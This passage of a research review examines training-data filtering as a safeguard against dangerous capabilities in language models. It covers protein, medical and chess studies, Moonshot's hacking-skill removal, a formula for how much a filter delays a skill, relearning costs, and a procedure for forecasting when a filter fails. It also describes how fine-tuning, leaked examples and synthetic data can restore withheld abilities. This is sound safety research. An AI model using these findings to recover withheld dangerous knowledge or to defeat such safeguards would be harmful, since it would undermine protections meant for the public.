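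At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the correlation on viral proteins by 0.124. That is almost exactly the difference between the two gains in the bottom row, so filtered and unfiltered models hardly differed at 8 million parameters. The gap grew because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. The filtered models still improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, with a 95% range of 13% to 60%.

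The filter's effect varied widely between viruses. In the largest models, one family of viruses accounted for about three quarters of the damage to the models' ability to fill in hidden letters. The unfiltered models had also predicted this family best, so there was more ability to lose. A laboratory that looked only at the average effect could therefore overestimate how much the filter reduced the models' ability on the other families.

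Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored most of the lost performance with modest resources, although larger models required more. Maiwald and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which Roland and colleagues found a widening gap in language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also tested removing medical text, using models of four sizes. Its method, also called DETER, combines document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The paper compared this with document filtering alone, which removed the fifth of the text that was most medical, and with token filtering. The table shows how much each method raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size.

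| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 3.94 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 4.19 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 4.79 |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 | 4.09 |

The last row is not fully comparable with the others because, at that size, Glarou and Jaggi filtered out 20% of tokens instead of 15% and made DETER's suppression weaker. They did not change the document filter, and its effect stayed roughly constant while the models grew ninefold. If the larger unfiltered models were better at medicine, as one would expect, the document-filtered models must have improved by about the same amount.

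Relearning followed a similar pattern. After document filtering alone, the larger models needed no more medical text than the smaller ones to return to the unfiltered level. With DETER, the amount needed rose steeply with model size. But all three methods also raised the loss on biology questions, so none removed only medical knowledge.

### Reports from larger models

In January 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained why the company had decided against filtering training data as its approach to chemical and biological weapons. Removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought making it work would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as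 models use tools to do their own research. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

Kyle O'Brien, a joint lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, replied in a personal capacity that accounts like this are useful but leave out too much. O'Brien asked how carefully Anthropic had built its filter, whether its tests covered textbook knowledge or practical work, and whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had replaced the removed text with harmless text from the same field. In O'Brien's own project, adding more general biology text had prevented most of the damage to permitted knowledge.

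O'Brien agreed that a simple filter would struggle to separate closely related knowledge, but suggested a way to reduce the harm to science. A company could train a model on filtered data for nearly all of its users, then train a copy further on the removed text for registered scientists.

Wei gave no figures, so the statement is weak evidence that filtering works less well as models grow. "Relatively small effects" would also fairly describe the 2.9-point drop that Chen and colleagues had measured at the same company. Wei and Chen's group may differ mainly in how much protection they expect a filter to provide.

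Moonshot did publish figures. According to the company's launch post, summarized in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model became better at exploiting software flaws as Moonshot increased its post-training (the training that follows pre-training). Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in the general data for an intermediate stage of training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages before releasing the model.

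On Moonshot's own hacking test, a version trained without this removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal therefore cancelled 9.5 of the 57.5 points gained since K3, or about 17%. Percentage points understate the effect near the top of the scale, since the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The released model can still do most of what Moonshot was trying to limit.

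Moonshot also applied its filter late. Maier infers that K3.1 Pro uses the same pre-trained base as K3. If so, the filter did not affect whatever the model had learned about security in pre-training. In Rathi and Radford's tests on models with up to 521 million parameters, a filter introduced 40% of the way through training was roughly a tenth as effective as one used from the beginning. The Kimi result is therefore a poor guide to what full filtering would achieve in a model of that size.

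### Falling behind while still improving

A widening gap and a rising ability are compatible. Suppose that loss on the withheld subject falls as a power of compute $C$, but more slowly for filtered models than for unfiltered ones, as Rathi and Radford found:

$$L_b = k_b C^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_f = k_f C^{-\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < \alpha.$$

Here $k_b$ and $k_f$ are constants. Finding the compute at which an unfiltered model matches the filtered loss, and dividing $C$ by it, gives the slowdown

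$$S = \left(\frac{k_f}{k_b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\gamma/\alpha}.$$

The slowdown grows with compute because $\gamma$ is smaller than $\alpha$, and the filtered model keeps improving because $\gamma$ is above zero. Marosi and Antal attribute both trends to how much of the withheld skill a model can learn from the remaining data. In the table's invented example, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the unfiltered loss by 10% and the filtered loss by 5%.

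| Compute | Unfiltered loss | Filtered loss | Unfiltered compute for the same loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 3.80 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 3.61 | 9.4 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 3.43 | 29 | 35 |

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a loss of 3.43, which an unfiltered model reaches with 29 units of compute and a filtered one with 1,000. The filter multiplies the compute needed by about 35 but doesn't prevent the danger. A developer who reported only that this multiple was growing could truthfully say that the filter was becoming more effective, even as the filtered model approached the dangerous loss.

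The slowdown can grow even when the gap in loss stays the same, because each drop in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. On the unfiltered curve in this table, a constant gap of 0.4 would mean an 8-fold slowdown in the first row and a 17-fold slowdown in the last. This may be why document filtering became more effective as models grew in Rathi and Radford's results but not in Glarou and Jaggi's, although the studies also used different tests and filters.

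These curves may not hold for much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that sufficiently capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a few examples in the prompt. The slowdown could then start to shrink, and tests on their models, which have up to 1.8 billion parameters, might not show this in advance.

### Where the remaining ability comes from

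None of these studies was designed to isolate implicit inference, and most of the ability that survived filtering has a simpler explanation. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, it came from relevant text that the classifier missed. About 77% of their documents contained at least one medical token, but their document classifier marked only 18% as medical, so many pages with a little medicine stayed in the training data. Both filters left most of the non-medical text in place, so a model could have inferred much the same things from that text under either filter. The difference between a slowdown of 30 and one of 7,000 probably comes mostly from missed medical text, though the bias in the measure also contributes.

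Another of their experiments supports this. They made the token classifier less accurate by flipping some of its labels at random, and even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. If the models had been getting most of their medical ability by inferring it from harmless text, a few more missed tokens should have made little difference. At these sizes, up to 521 million parameters, a better classifier would probably still have helped a great deal.

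The protein models' remaining progress is harder to explain by leakage, because the filter used recorded labels and the models had no tools or written reasoning. It probably came from overlap between subjects. Filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of its fitness. Stability depends on physical rules that all proteins share, so a model can learn much of what it needs from non-viral proteins. The filtered data in this comparison also still contained proteins from other organisms that are closely related to viral ones.

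This kind of overlap is close to inductive implicit inference. The models applied rules learned from permitted proteins to cases they had never seen, and no training example stated the answers. But they did not have to piece together a specific missing fact from scattered clues, as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden cities. A developer could reasonably count the protein result as a case where filtering failed because the model inferred what was removed, but it is weak evidence that a model could recover a specific secret.

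Overlap and reasoning in context are the most likely explanations for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Exploiting a software flaw depends heavily on understanding code, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. The test also gave the model the program's source code and a short hint, so it could work out much of the answer from those. Security text from pre-training may also have helped. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. Hacking skill draws on a much larger share, so it should be harder to filter out at any model size.

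Jerry Wei's two main objections to filtering training data are the breadth of the relevant science, which is a problem of overlap, and the use of tools, which let a model find information while in use. Anthropic's narrow filter may also have had so little effect partly because the model inferred what was removed, but Wei gave no evidence that would distinguish inference from leakage.

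## Can the delay that filtering causes be predicted from small models?

In the most direct test so far, Marosi and Antal withheld single skills from models of many sizes, measured how far each skill fell behind, and used the smaller models to predict the delay in larger ones. The predictions were quite accurate, but each one started from an unfiltered model of the larger size, and none of the skills was a hidden fact like the identity of City 50337.

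### Withholding one skill at a time

An ordinary filter removes whole passages, so a filtered model also misses everything else those passages would have taught it. Marosi and Antal mostly used a cleaner method called target thinning. Like one of Rathi and Radford's token filters, it leaves the text intact and excludes tokens from the loss, but it keeps a chosen fraction $f$ of the tokens that exercise the skill in the loss. A model trains on every example of the skill when $f = 1$ and on none when $f = 0$.

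| Training data | Example of a withheld skill |
|---|---|
| Chess games | Getting out of check |
| Games of Othello | Passing when there is no legal move |
| Molecules written as strings of characters | Closing a ring of atoms |
| Nested brackets of four kinds | Choosing the right closing bracket |
| Web text | Matching a verb to its subject, or naming a country's capital |

Replying to check in chess is a skill that is especially easy to label and measure. A player whose king is under attack must move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack, and every other move is illegal. The king is in check in about 7% of positions. Each move is one token, and a program can list the legal moves exactly, so the labels avoid the errors a classifier makes when it marks biology documents. The score $q$ is the probability the model gives to legal moves, divided by the total probability it gives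 to legal moves and moves that leave the king under attack.

Marosi and Antal compared models at equal background loss, meaning the prediction error on everything except the thinned tokens. A chess model with 9.7 million parameters, trained on 10% of the replies to check, had a background loss 0.40 nats lower when it reached $q = 0.70$ than an unfiltered model did at the same point. Removing the same number of random moves from the loss caused no delay, so the delay came from the missing replies to check rather than from training on fewer moves.

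Thinning leaves the replies a model doesn't train on in its context, whereas a document filter would remove them. Marosi and Antal therefore also removed whole games that contained a check, until the same share of replies remained. The resulting delay was 78% to 87% as long as the delay from thinning, so leaving the replies in context did not produce the effect.

### A formula for the delay

Marosi and Antal derive the size of the effect from a simple account of how a model predicts a move. When the king is in check, the model's prediction reflects what followed similar positions in training. Among these examples, replies to check count with weight $f$, and those from the rest of the data have a combined weight $w$.

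Suppose the replies to check put a share $s$ of their probability on moves that are legal in this position, and none on moves that leave the king under attack. The other examples put a share $r$ on the legal moves and $u$ on the unsafe ones. The odds of a legal move are then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{fs + wr}{wu}.$$

Dividing by the same expression at $f = 1$ removes $u$. If $\tau$ stands for $wr/s$, what remains is $(f+\tau)/(1+\tau)$. Taking logarithms gives the relation between a thinned and an unthinned model at the same background loss $L$:

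$$\operatorname{logit} q(L,f) = \operatorname{logit} q(L,1) + \ln\left(\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}\right).$$

The corpus support $\tau$ is how much the rest of the training data teaches the skill, relative to what the skill's own examples add. A model with no examples never learns the skill if $\tau$ is zero, while filtering hardly matters if $\tau$ is very large. Researchers can calculate $\tau$ from two models, one trained with all the examples and one with none ($f = 0$), because the second model's odds divided by the first's equal $\tau/(1+\tau)$.

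In the chess models, corpus support was about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats and about 0.0145 at 1.85 nats. With 10% of the examples kept, the shifts are

$$\ln\left(\frac{0.25}{1.15}\right) \approx -1.53 \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\left(\frac{0.1145}{1.0145}\right) \approx -2.18.$$

If the unfiltered model gives 95% to legal moves, its logit is 2.94. The thinned model's logit would be 1.42 (81%) in the first case and 0.76 (68%) in the second. The table repeats the calculation for other filters, keeping the unfiltered score at 95%.

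| Examples kept | Score if $\tau = 0.15$ | Score if $\tau = 0.0145$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 30% | 88% | 85% |
| 10% | 81% | 68% |
| 1% | 73% | 31% |
| None | 71% | 21% |

Corpus support also determines how much a better classifier would help. Cutting the missed examples from 10% to 1% lowers the score by 8 points in the middle column and by 37 in the last. Removing these examples has little effect when the model can learn the skill well from the rest of the data, but a large effect when it can't, because it then learns the skill mostly from the missed examples.

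These figures apply to a single position. Marosi and Antal's measured scores pool thousands of positions. In many of these, the model is almost certain to be right or wrong, so the same shift hardly changes the result. The logit of a pooled score therefore moves only 0.55 to 0.67 times as far. At 0.6 times, a pooled score of 95% would fall to about 88% instead of 81%, and to about 84% instead of 68%.

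With an adjustment for pooling, the formula predicted the scores of 15 thinned chess models with a typical error of 0.039 logits, without being fitted to those models. Leaving out corpus support raised the error to 0.92 logits. For 7-billion-parameter models trained on 30% of the tokens stating a country's capital, the error was 0.14 logits, less than half the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

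This is better evidence for the formula than for the account behind it. The derivation allows each position to have its own corpus support, but Marosi and Antal used one value for all positions. When they used separate values, which follows the derivation more closely, the error in the 9.7-million-parameter models rose from 0.039 to 0.20 logits. The formula may therefore work partly for reasons that the derivation leaves out.

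### Why the gap widens while the filtered model improves

Corpus support ($\tau$) fell about tenfold as the chess models improved, which means a larger deficit under the formula. Support fell because models with all the examples improved faster than models with none, not because the rest of the data taught them less. As background loss fell from 2.8 to 1.85 nats, the odds of a legal reply grew fivefold in models with all the examples and 1.5-fold in models with none.

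Marosi and Antal give the same explanation for the widening gap that Rathi and Radford found. The widening should be clearest with the strictest filters. As background loss fell from 2.6 to 1.8 nats, the deficit grew by 0.22 logits in chess models trained with 30% of the examples kept and by 1.39 logits in models trained with none kept.

### Forecasts for larger models

At a given background loss, corpus support hardly depended on model size. In models with 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters, keeping only 10% of the replies to check delayed the skill by 0.29 to 0.49 nats, depending on the skill level. A tenfold increase in model size changed the delay by at most 0.03 nats. Marosi and Antal could therefore measure the effect of thinning in small models and apply it to large ones.

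A fit to chess models with up to 431 million parameters predicted the scores of thinned models with 1.28 billion and 3 billion. On web text, a fit to models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters predicted the delays for six skills at 7 billion, with an average error of 0.058 nats. The same procedure was off by 0.067 nats at 300 million parameters and 0.063 at 1 billion, so the error did not grow with model size.

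These forecasts cover only the filter's effect. To predict the filtered model's score, Marosi and Antal added the predicted effect to the learning curve of an unthinned model of the larger size. A laboratory could train that model, but doing so would double the cost and create the dangerous model that the filter was meant to prevent. Otherwise it would have to extrapolate the unfiltered curve from small models, which would introduce further errors.

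The 7-billion-parameter models were also much weaker than their size suggests. Marosi and Antal trained them on fewer than 4 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter instead of the usual 20. This took only slightly more compute than training a 1-billion-parameter model at the usual ratio. The forecasts therefore carried over to a larger network, but one that lacked the abilities of an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model.

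Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) provide independent evidence in *Small-to-Large Generalization* that small models respond to changes in data much as larger ones do. They trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets and compared the losses on six tests. Datasets that lowered the loss of a 57-million-parameter model generally also lowered the loss of the largest model, which used 175 times as much compute. This held even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. The smallest models predicted the larger models' results less reliably on two tests, one of which measures recall of trivia. Because they compared training datasets with each other, their result is better evidence that small models can predict which filter will work best than that they can predict when a filter will fail.

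### What models learned without any examples

Thinned models with $f = 0$ are still trained on replies to check, so models trained only on games without a check give the clearest test of what models can learn from the rest of the data. Marosi and Antal gave these models held-out games up to the first check, asked for the next move, and compared the results with those of models trained on ordinary games.

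In 65% to 68% of the games, the filtered models gave the player's actual move a higher probability than any other legal reply. Models trained on ordinary games did so in 68% to 71%, and always choosing the move that is most common in general would score about 41%. The filtered models therefore did nearly as well by this measure, but it ignores illegal moves, to which they gave about half of their probability. They often ranked a good legal reply above the others without having learned that they had to reply to the check.

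A stricter test used pairs of positions and compared the same two moves by a piece in both. One move is legal only in the first position, and the other only in the second. A model passes if it prefers the legal move in both positions. A model that ignores the position always fails, and one that guesses separately in each position passes 25% of the time.

| Parameters | Probability on legal moves, filtered | Unfiltered | Pairs passed, filtered | Unfiltered |
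|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million | 45% | 85% | 65% | 93% |
| 24 million | 48% | 89% | 70% | 96% |
| 64 million | 51% | 91% | 75% | 97% |
| 163 million | 52% | 90% | 78% | 97% |

The filtered models' scores rose steadily with size, without a sudden jump. These results are the closest that research on filtering has come to a growth curve for an ability learned without examples. They cover only four model sizes, spanning a 17-fold range of parameters, with one training run at each size. Marosi and Antal also trained the largest filtered model on a quarter fewer tokens than the others.

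The result was different for ring closure in molecules. SMILES notation marks a ring by writing the same digit where the ring opens and where it closes, so benzene is c1ccccc1. A model trained without the closing digits gave the right digit a probability of 0.04% and usually wrote another atom instead. That probability rose to 36% two training steps after the closing digits returned to the training data, and to 60% after twelve. A developer who tested the model only before they returned would miss this and conclude that it had learned nothing about closing rings.

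### How quickly a withheld skill returns

Marosi and Antal also restored the filtered examples partway through training and counted the tokens each model then needed to reach a fixed level. Chess models at their lowest background loss needed only 0.10% to 0.78% as many tokens as a fresh model, or 3.1% to 7.5% counting a short warm-up. The warm-up restored the training algorithm's settings and contained no moves made in reply to check.

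A good chess model might learn any new rule quickly, so the experiment also included a permuted rule. Each correct reply was replaced in training with a different move, and the same move always got the same replacement. Fresh models learned the true and permuted rules equally fast. Models that had trained without replies to check needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the permuted rule as for the true one, so much of their advantage was specific to real chess.

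Some of the advantage was general, though. In one set of runs from late in training, the true rule took at most 0.78% of the tokens a fresh model needed. The permuted rule took up to 16.6 times as many tokens as the true rule, but that was still only about 13% of what a fresh model needed.

The cost fell as models improved generally, and Marosi and Antal could predict it from how well an unfiltered model does at the same background loss. It fell about tenfold in chess and web text, and about fourfold in molecules, for each logit by which the unfiltered model exceeded the target level. For example, if the target is 60% and an unfiltered chess model scores 90%, the difference is 1.8 logits, and their fitted line gives a cost of about 0.3%.

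Marosi and Antal looked at pairs of runs that began with scores close to the minimum and tried to predict which model would regain the skill sooner. Predictions based on the filtered model's score were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while those based on the unfiltered model's margin over the target were right 85% of the time.

A filtered model also relearned a whole subject quickly. Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the text about Rust, a programming language, from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on Rust terms was 52%, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When training resumed on unfiltered text, the filtered model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

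It is less clear that larger models need less compute to regain a skill. When Marosi and Antal removed astronomy, Rust or Chinese from models with 20 to 300 million parameters, the relative compute needed to close half the gap showed no trend with size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their pre-training compute to recover. But Maiwald and colleagues found that the compute needed rises with size in protein models, from 4.1 to 4.6 × 10¹⁸ operations at 650 million parameters to 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ at 3 billion.

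The protein models had to match an unfiltered model of their own size, a target that rises as models grow. The larger ones learned faster per training step, but they had more to regain. Marosi and Antal's fixed target is more relevant to a developer worried about a fixed level of danger. The amount of pre-training also matters. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, so the same amount of fine-tuning was smaller relative to pre-training, while Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount of text at every size.

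Filtering still protected better than removing a skill afterwards. Chess models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had learned the skill and then had it suppressed.

### Where the formula fails

The formula worked without fitted parameters only for chess and capitals. It missed by 0.26 to 0.80 logits on five skills from the other domains, and by 1.7 on one bracket skill. An error of 1.7 logits could turn a predicted 50% into 85%. Fitting the parameters separately at each background loss reduced the errors to between 0.10 and 0.42 logits, but this requires several thinned models for every skill, and the skill has to be measurable in small models.

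The formula also assumes that thinning does not change how the model represents the relevant positions. This is plausible for chess, where one rule covers every check and ordinary moves also depend on that rule, but less so for unrelated facts, which a model must store one by one.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the data, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped. At 20%, the model still recalled almost nothing after about 3,000 passes over each biography. When Gu and colleagues increased model size at a fixed share, accuracy stayed near zero and then quickly rose above 60%.

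The jumps also appeared in the loss, so strict scoring did not create them. Gu and colleagues attribute them to limited capacity. A small model lowers its total loss most by using its capacity for ordinary text, and storing the biographies becomes worthwhile only when the model is large enough or the biographies are common enough. The share of biographies needed for the jump falls as a power of model size, so the jump can be predicted if some models in the series have already passed it.

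This could matter for a subject made up of many separate facts, such as the properties of particular pathogens. A larger model might learn a great deal from the text that a filter misses, even if small models learn nothing from it. However, the invented facts were stated outright in the training data, so the experiment tests memorization of missed text, not inference.

### A general skill or a hidden fact?

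The chess result has some features of inductive implicit inference. The training games contained no replies to check and no statement of the rule that a king must not be left under attack. The models had to infer the rule from the moves players did and did not make in thousands of other positions.

But those positions required much of the same skill. Even when no king is in check, a player may not move the king onto an attacked square or move a piece that shields it. When Marosi and Antal removed such positions from the loss, the estimated corpus support for replies to check fell by 63%. Removing a random group of about 29% of positions lowered it by only 33%, and removing a random group of about 16% lowered it by only 19%.

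The models also did not learn escaping from check as one general rule. After training on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player cannot block, a model put 90% of its probability on legal moves in new positions of that kind, up from 57%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, that share fell from 39% to 35%. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that the model learned particular kinds of reply.

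Transfer of a general skill therefore explains the chess result better than inference of a hidden fact does. In *Connecting the Dots*, the link between "City 50337" and Paris was arbitrary, so a model that knew more geography would still have needed the clues to find it. Its test questions also took a different form from its training documents, whereas the chess models only had to predict another move.

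The capitals experiment tested facts but did not hide them. Marosi and Antal excluded a capital from the loss only when it came within 128 tokens after the name of its country. The model could still learn the connection from text that named the capital before the country or more than 128 tokens after it, so the corpus support for capitals probably included many plain statements of the answer.

*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the hidden-city experiment. The researchers added text about eight invented things while pre-training models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. These belonged to a hidden tree of categories, and members of a category shared properties, but the text never named the categories. One further property appeared with only one member. For that member's closest relative, the models gave this property a higher probability than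 similar properties of more distant members. The difference vanished when the researchers removed the shared properties that revealed the categories.

Longer general pre-training before the new text strengthened this effect, but larger models showed it more weakly when given the same amount of text. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize each fact before there is much reason to group the facts. Longer training and larger size both lower background loss, so a forecast based only on background loss could get the direction wrong for this kind of inference. The clues were not widely scattered, though, since a single training sequence listed all the members and properties at one level of the tree.

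An experiment could combine the two lines of research by making the withheld skill the ability to identify a city from its code name. Researchers would scatter clues about the city's distance from other cities through ordinary pre-training text, and add documents that state which city the code name stands for. They would then remove some or all of those statements while keeping the clues. Comparing models trained with all of the statements and with none of them, at equal background loss, would measure the corpus support for that one fact. Repeating the comparison without the clues would show how much of the support came from guessing famous cities.

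A second test would be to restore the statements, teaching some models the true city for each code name and others a shuffled list. If a model had inferred the cities from the clues, it should learn the true list faster than the shuffled one, even if it had scored zero when asked to name them. Otherwise, the two lists should take equally long to learn. This would be cleaner than the chess comparison because general knowledge does not favour either list.

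Running the same experiment at several model sizes could show whether corpus support for a hidden fact changes smoothly with size, as it did for replies to check, or stays near zero until models reach a certain size, as recall of the biographies did. If it changes smoothly, researchers could use small models to forecast the inference before any model answers correctly. If there is a threshold, a forecast would need results from at least a few models above it.

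## How much warning could a laboratory have that its filter will fail?

A simple calculation suggests that filtering could delay a withheld ability by one to two years, but small changes in the assumptions change that estimate greatly. A laboratory could combine the methods described so far into a procedure for forecasting when its filter will fail. None of the studies behind these methods carried a forecast all the way from small filtered models to the failure of a real filter, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

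### A forecasting procedure

The laboratory first chooses harmless skills to stand in for the dangerous one, much as Rathi and Radford used medicine. It needs several because delays differ a lot between skills. Marosi and Antal reduced the number of training runs needed by withholding examples of several skills from the same models. In one set of 24 small runs on web text, they varied four skills at once, keeping all, 30% or 10% of the examples of each. They used different combinations across the models so they could separate the effects of each skill.

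At least one stand-in should be a planted hidden fact, such as the city behind a code name, to test whether the model can infer it from scattered clues. The laboratory has to assume that results for the stand-ins will also hold for the dangerous subject. This is more plausible if the stand-ins appear in about the same share of documents as the dangerous subject and overlap with permitted subjects to a similar degree.

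The laboratory should set the failure level before it sees any results. In chess, the delay depended on the level, so a laboratory that chose the level afterwards could choose one that gave the delay it wanted. Experts have to judge which score on medical questions corresponds to dangerous knowledge of viruses, and the scaling experiments don't help with that judgement.

The laboratory then trains small, well-tuned models of several sizes with the same recipe, some on all the data, some on data passed through the real filter and some on data with every known example removed. For each stand-in, it measures the delay in background loss and fits that delay to the share of examples kept and the size of the model. Some filtered models will never reach the failure level. The fit has to include the delay covered by their training as a lower bound, since leaving these models out would make the filter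 look weaker than it is.

This is the best-supported step. The forecasts for 7-billion-parameter models were off by an average of 0.058 nats. In chess, the fitted response also held when Marosi and Antal changed the learning-rate schedule, which is some evidence that it can hold when the training recipe changes. But the laboratory still has to assume that it holds for models trained on far more text.

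The forecast itself has two parts. The warning is still $C^*/C_0$, the filter's failure point relative to the compute of the largest model so far. If an unfiltered model reaches the failure level at compute $C_b$, then

$$\frac{C^*}{C_0} = \frac{C_b}{C_0} \times \frac{C^*}{C_b}.$$

The last ratio is the effect of the filter. The one before it is an ordinary forecast of an unfiltered model's ability, which is much harder to make when small models score at chance. Snell and colleagues could forecast ability at most about four times the compute ahead. If unfiltered models passed the failure level some time ago, $C_b/C_0$ is below 1 and part of the filter's delay has already passed.

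Finally, the laboratory checks the forecast at intermediate sizes. Before training each larger model, it writes down a prediction and a margin of error, and it stops relying on the curve if the result falls well outside the margin. A company is unlikely to leave medicine out of a commercial model's training data just to check a forecast. To extend the check to full-sized models, it could more easily add clues about a few invented code names without the answers.

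### What a delay is worth in compute

Suppose that an unfiltered model reaches the failure level when its background loss is still 1.0 nat above the lowest loss that any amount of scaling could achieve. This remaining 1.0 nat is the reducible loss, $R$. Suppose also that the filter delays the ability by $\Delta = 0.3$ nats, near the bottom of the range for chess, and that $R$ falls as $C^{-0.15}$. The filtered model then has to bring its reducible loss down to 0.7 nats, which takes

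$$\frac{C^*}{C_b} = \left(\frac{R}{R-\Delta}\right)^{1/0.15} = \left(\frac{1}{0.7}\right)^{1/0.15} \approx 11$$

times as much compute. If the delay is wrong by 0.058 nats in either direction, the answer is anywhere from 6 to 19 times. That is not a worst case, because 0.058 is an average error and some forecasts will miss by more. The exponent matters as well. The refitted scaling law from Besiroglu and colleagues implies about 0.18 for models that balance size and data, which would reduce the 11 to about 7.

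A bigger problem is that these numbers describe a small model. Under the refitted law, a reducible loss of 1.0 nat corresponds to a model with about 400 million parameters. At 0.5 nats, overcoming the same 0.3-nat delay takes about 450 times the compute, and an error of 0.058 nats in the delay widens that estimate to between 80 and 4,400 times. A model with 70 billion parameters has only about 0.15 nats of reducible loss left, so no amount of compute could overcome a 0.3-nat delay.

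Taken literally, this means that a filter that holds until models reach that size will never fail. A safer conclusion is that nobody knows the delay at such low losses. Marosi and Antal trained their 7-billion-parameter models on so little text that the refitted law would put them at roughly 0.8 nats of reducible loss, although their data and recipe were different. If the delay shrinks as models improve, staying at 30% of the reducible loss, models need 11 times the compute to overcome the filter at every size. If it stays at 0.3 nats, the filter becomes permanent. Experiments on small models cannot settle which is closer to the truth, because small models never reach losses that low.

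### From compute to calendar time

If the compute behind a laboratory's largest models grows 4.5-fold a year, an 11-fold delay lasts about 1.6 years, and delays of 6-fold to 19-fold last 1.2 to 2.0 years. The growth rate is an assumption that a laboratory would replace with its own plans for its next few models.

Better algorithms shorten the delay because they let a model reach a given loss with less compute. Effective compute counts both growth in compute and gains in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which each improves threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. If AI systems doubled the pace of research, one year would bring two years' progress, or an 81-fold gain. The table shows how long the delay would last at each rate.

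| Yearly growth in effective compute | 6-fold delay | 11-fold delay | 19-fold delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 20 months | 26 months | 32 months |
| 4.5 times | 15 months | 19 months | 24 months |
| 9 times | 10 months | 13 months | 16 months |
| 81 times | 5 months | 6 months | 8 months |

These periods begin when an unfiltered model reaches the failure level. If that happened at a fifth of the compute the laboratory uses now, a filter that delays failure until compute is 11 times higher would fail after a further 2.2-fold increase. At 4.5-fold growth a year, that takes about six months.

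Stating the forecast in background loss rather than dates avoids some of this uncertainty. A new algorithm changes when a model reaches a given loss, but not necessarily the loss at which the filter fails. If that loss stays the same, the laboratory can keep the fitted delay and revise only the dates. A new mix of training data can change the loss at which the filter fails, because it can change how much the permitted text teaches the withheld skill.

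### What the forecast would miss

The forecast depends on the share of relevant examples that the filter leaves behind, and this can be much larger than the classifier's error rate suggests. In Marosi and Antal's chess data, 94% of games contained a check. When they removed such games, they replaced them with others from the same source, some of which also contained checks. If a filter catches a fraction $r$ of the relevant documents, and a fraction $c$ of all documents is relevant, the share of examples left is

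$$f = \frac{1-r}{1-cr}.$$

With $c = 0.942$, a filter that catches 90% of the relevant games leaves 66% of the examples, and it has to catch 99.4% to leave 10%. For a subject found in 1% of documents, catching 90% leaves about 10%. Broad skills like programming are therefore much harder to filter than narrow ones. Even for narrow subjects, a simple classifier can reach a limit. On web text, Marosi and Antal could not leave less than 10% of the astronomy text by adjusting their classifier's cut-off, and had to use their reference labels to remove more.

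Synthetic training data can undo a filter less visibly. If an unfiltered model generated part of the training text, that text may contain the withheld facts or new clues to them. The forecast would account for this only if the small models trained on the same synthetic text, and a laboratory that later used a different model to generate the text would need to measure the delay again.

The fitted curve also covers only pre-training, though later training can quickly restore an ability. Marosi and Antal withheld capital cities from two 7-billion-parameter models and then returned them at six points in training. At the three earliest points, neither model reached the target level. At the last point, they needed only 1.8% and 1.1% as many tokens as a fresh model. A small amount of relevant post-training data that has little effect on one model could therefore have a large effect on its successor.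 Leakage adds to this risk. Small chess models that had kept 3% of the examples needed only a quarter as much further training as models that had kept none.

The forecast also leaves out written reasoning and tools. A system that uses them could become dangerous well before $C^*$, so the laboratory needs to test it separately.

A curve fitted to smooth data also cannot give the probability of a sudden jump in models larger than those it was fitted to. Gu and colleagues found such a jump in recall of invented biographies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden change with scale among the limitations of its assessment of misalignment, and the same caution applies here. Testing models at closely spaced sizes would reveal a jump soon after it happened but would not predict it.

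### What companies and regulators require

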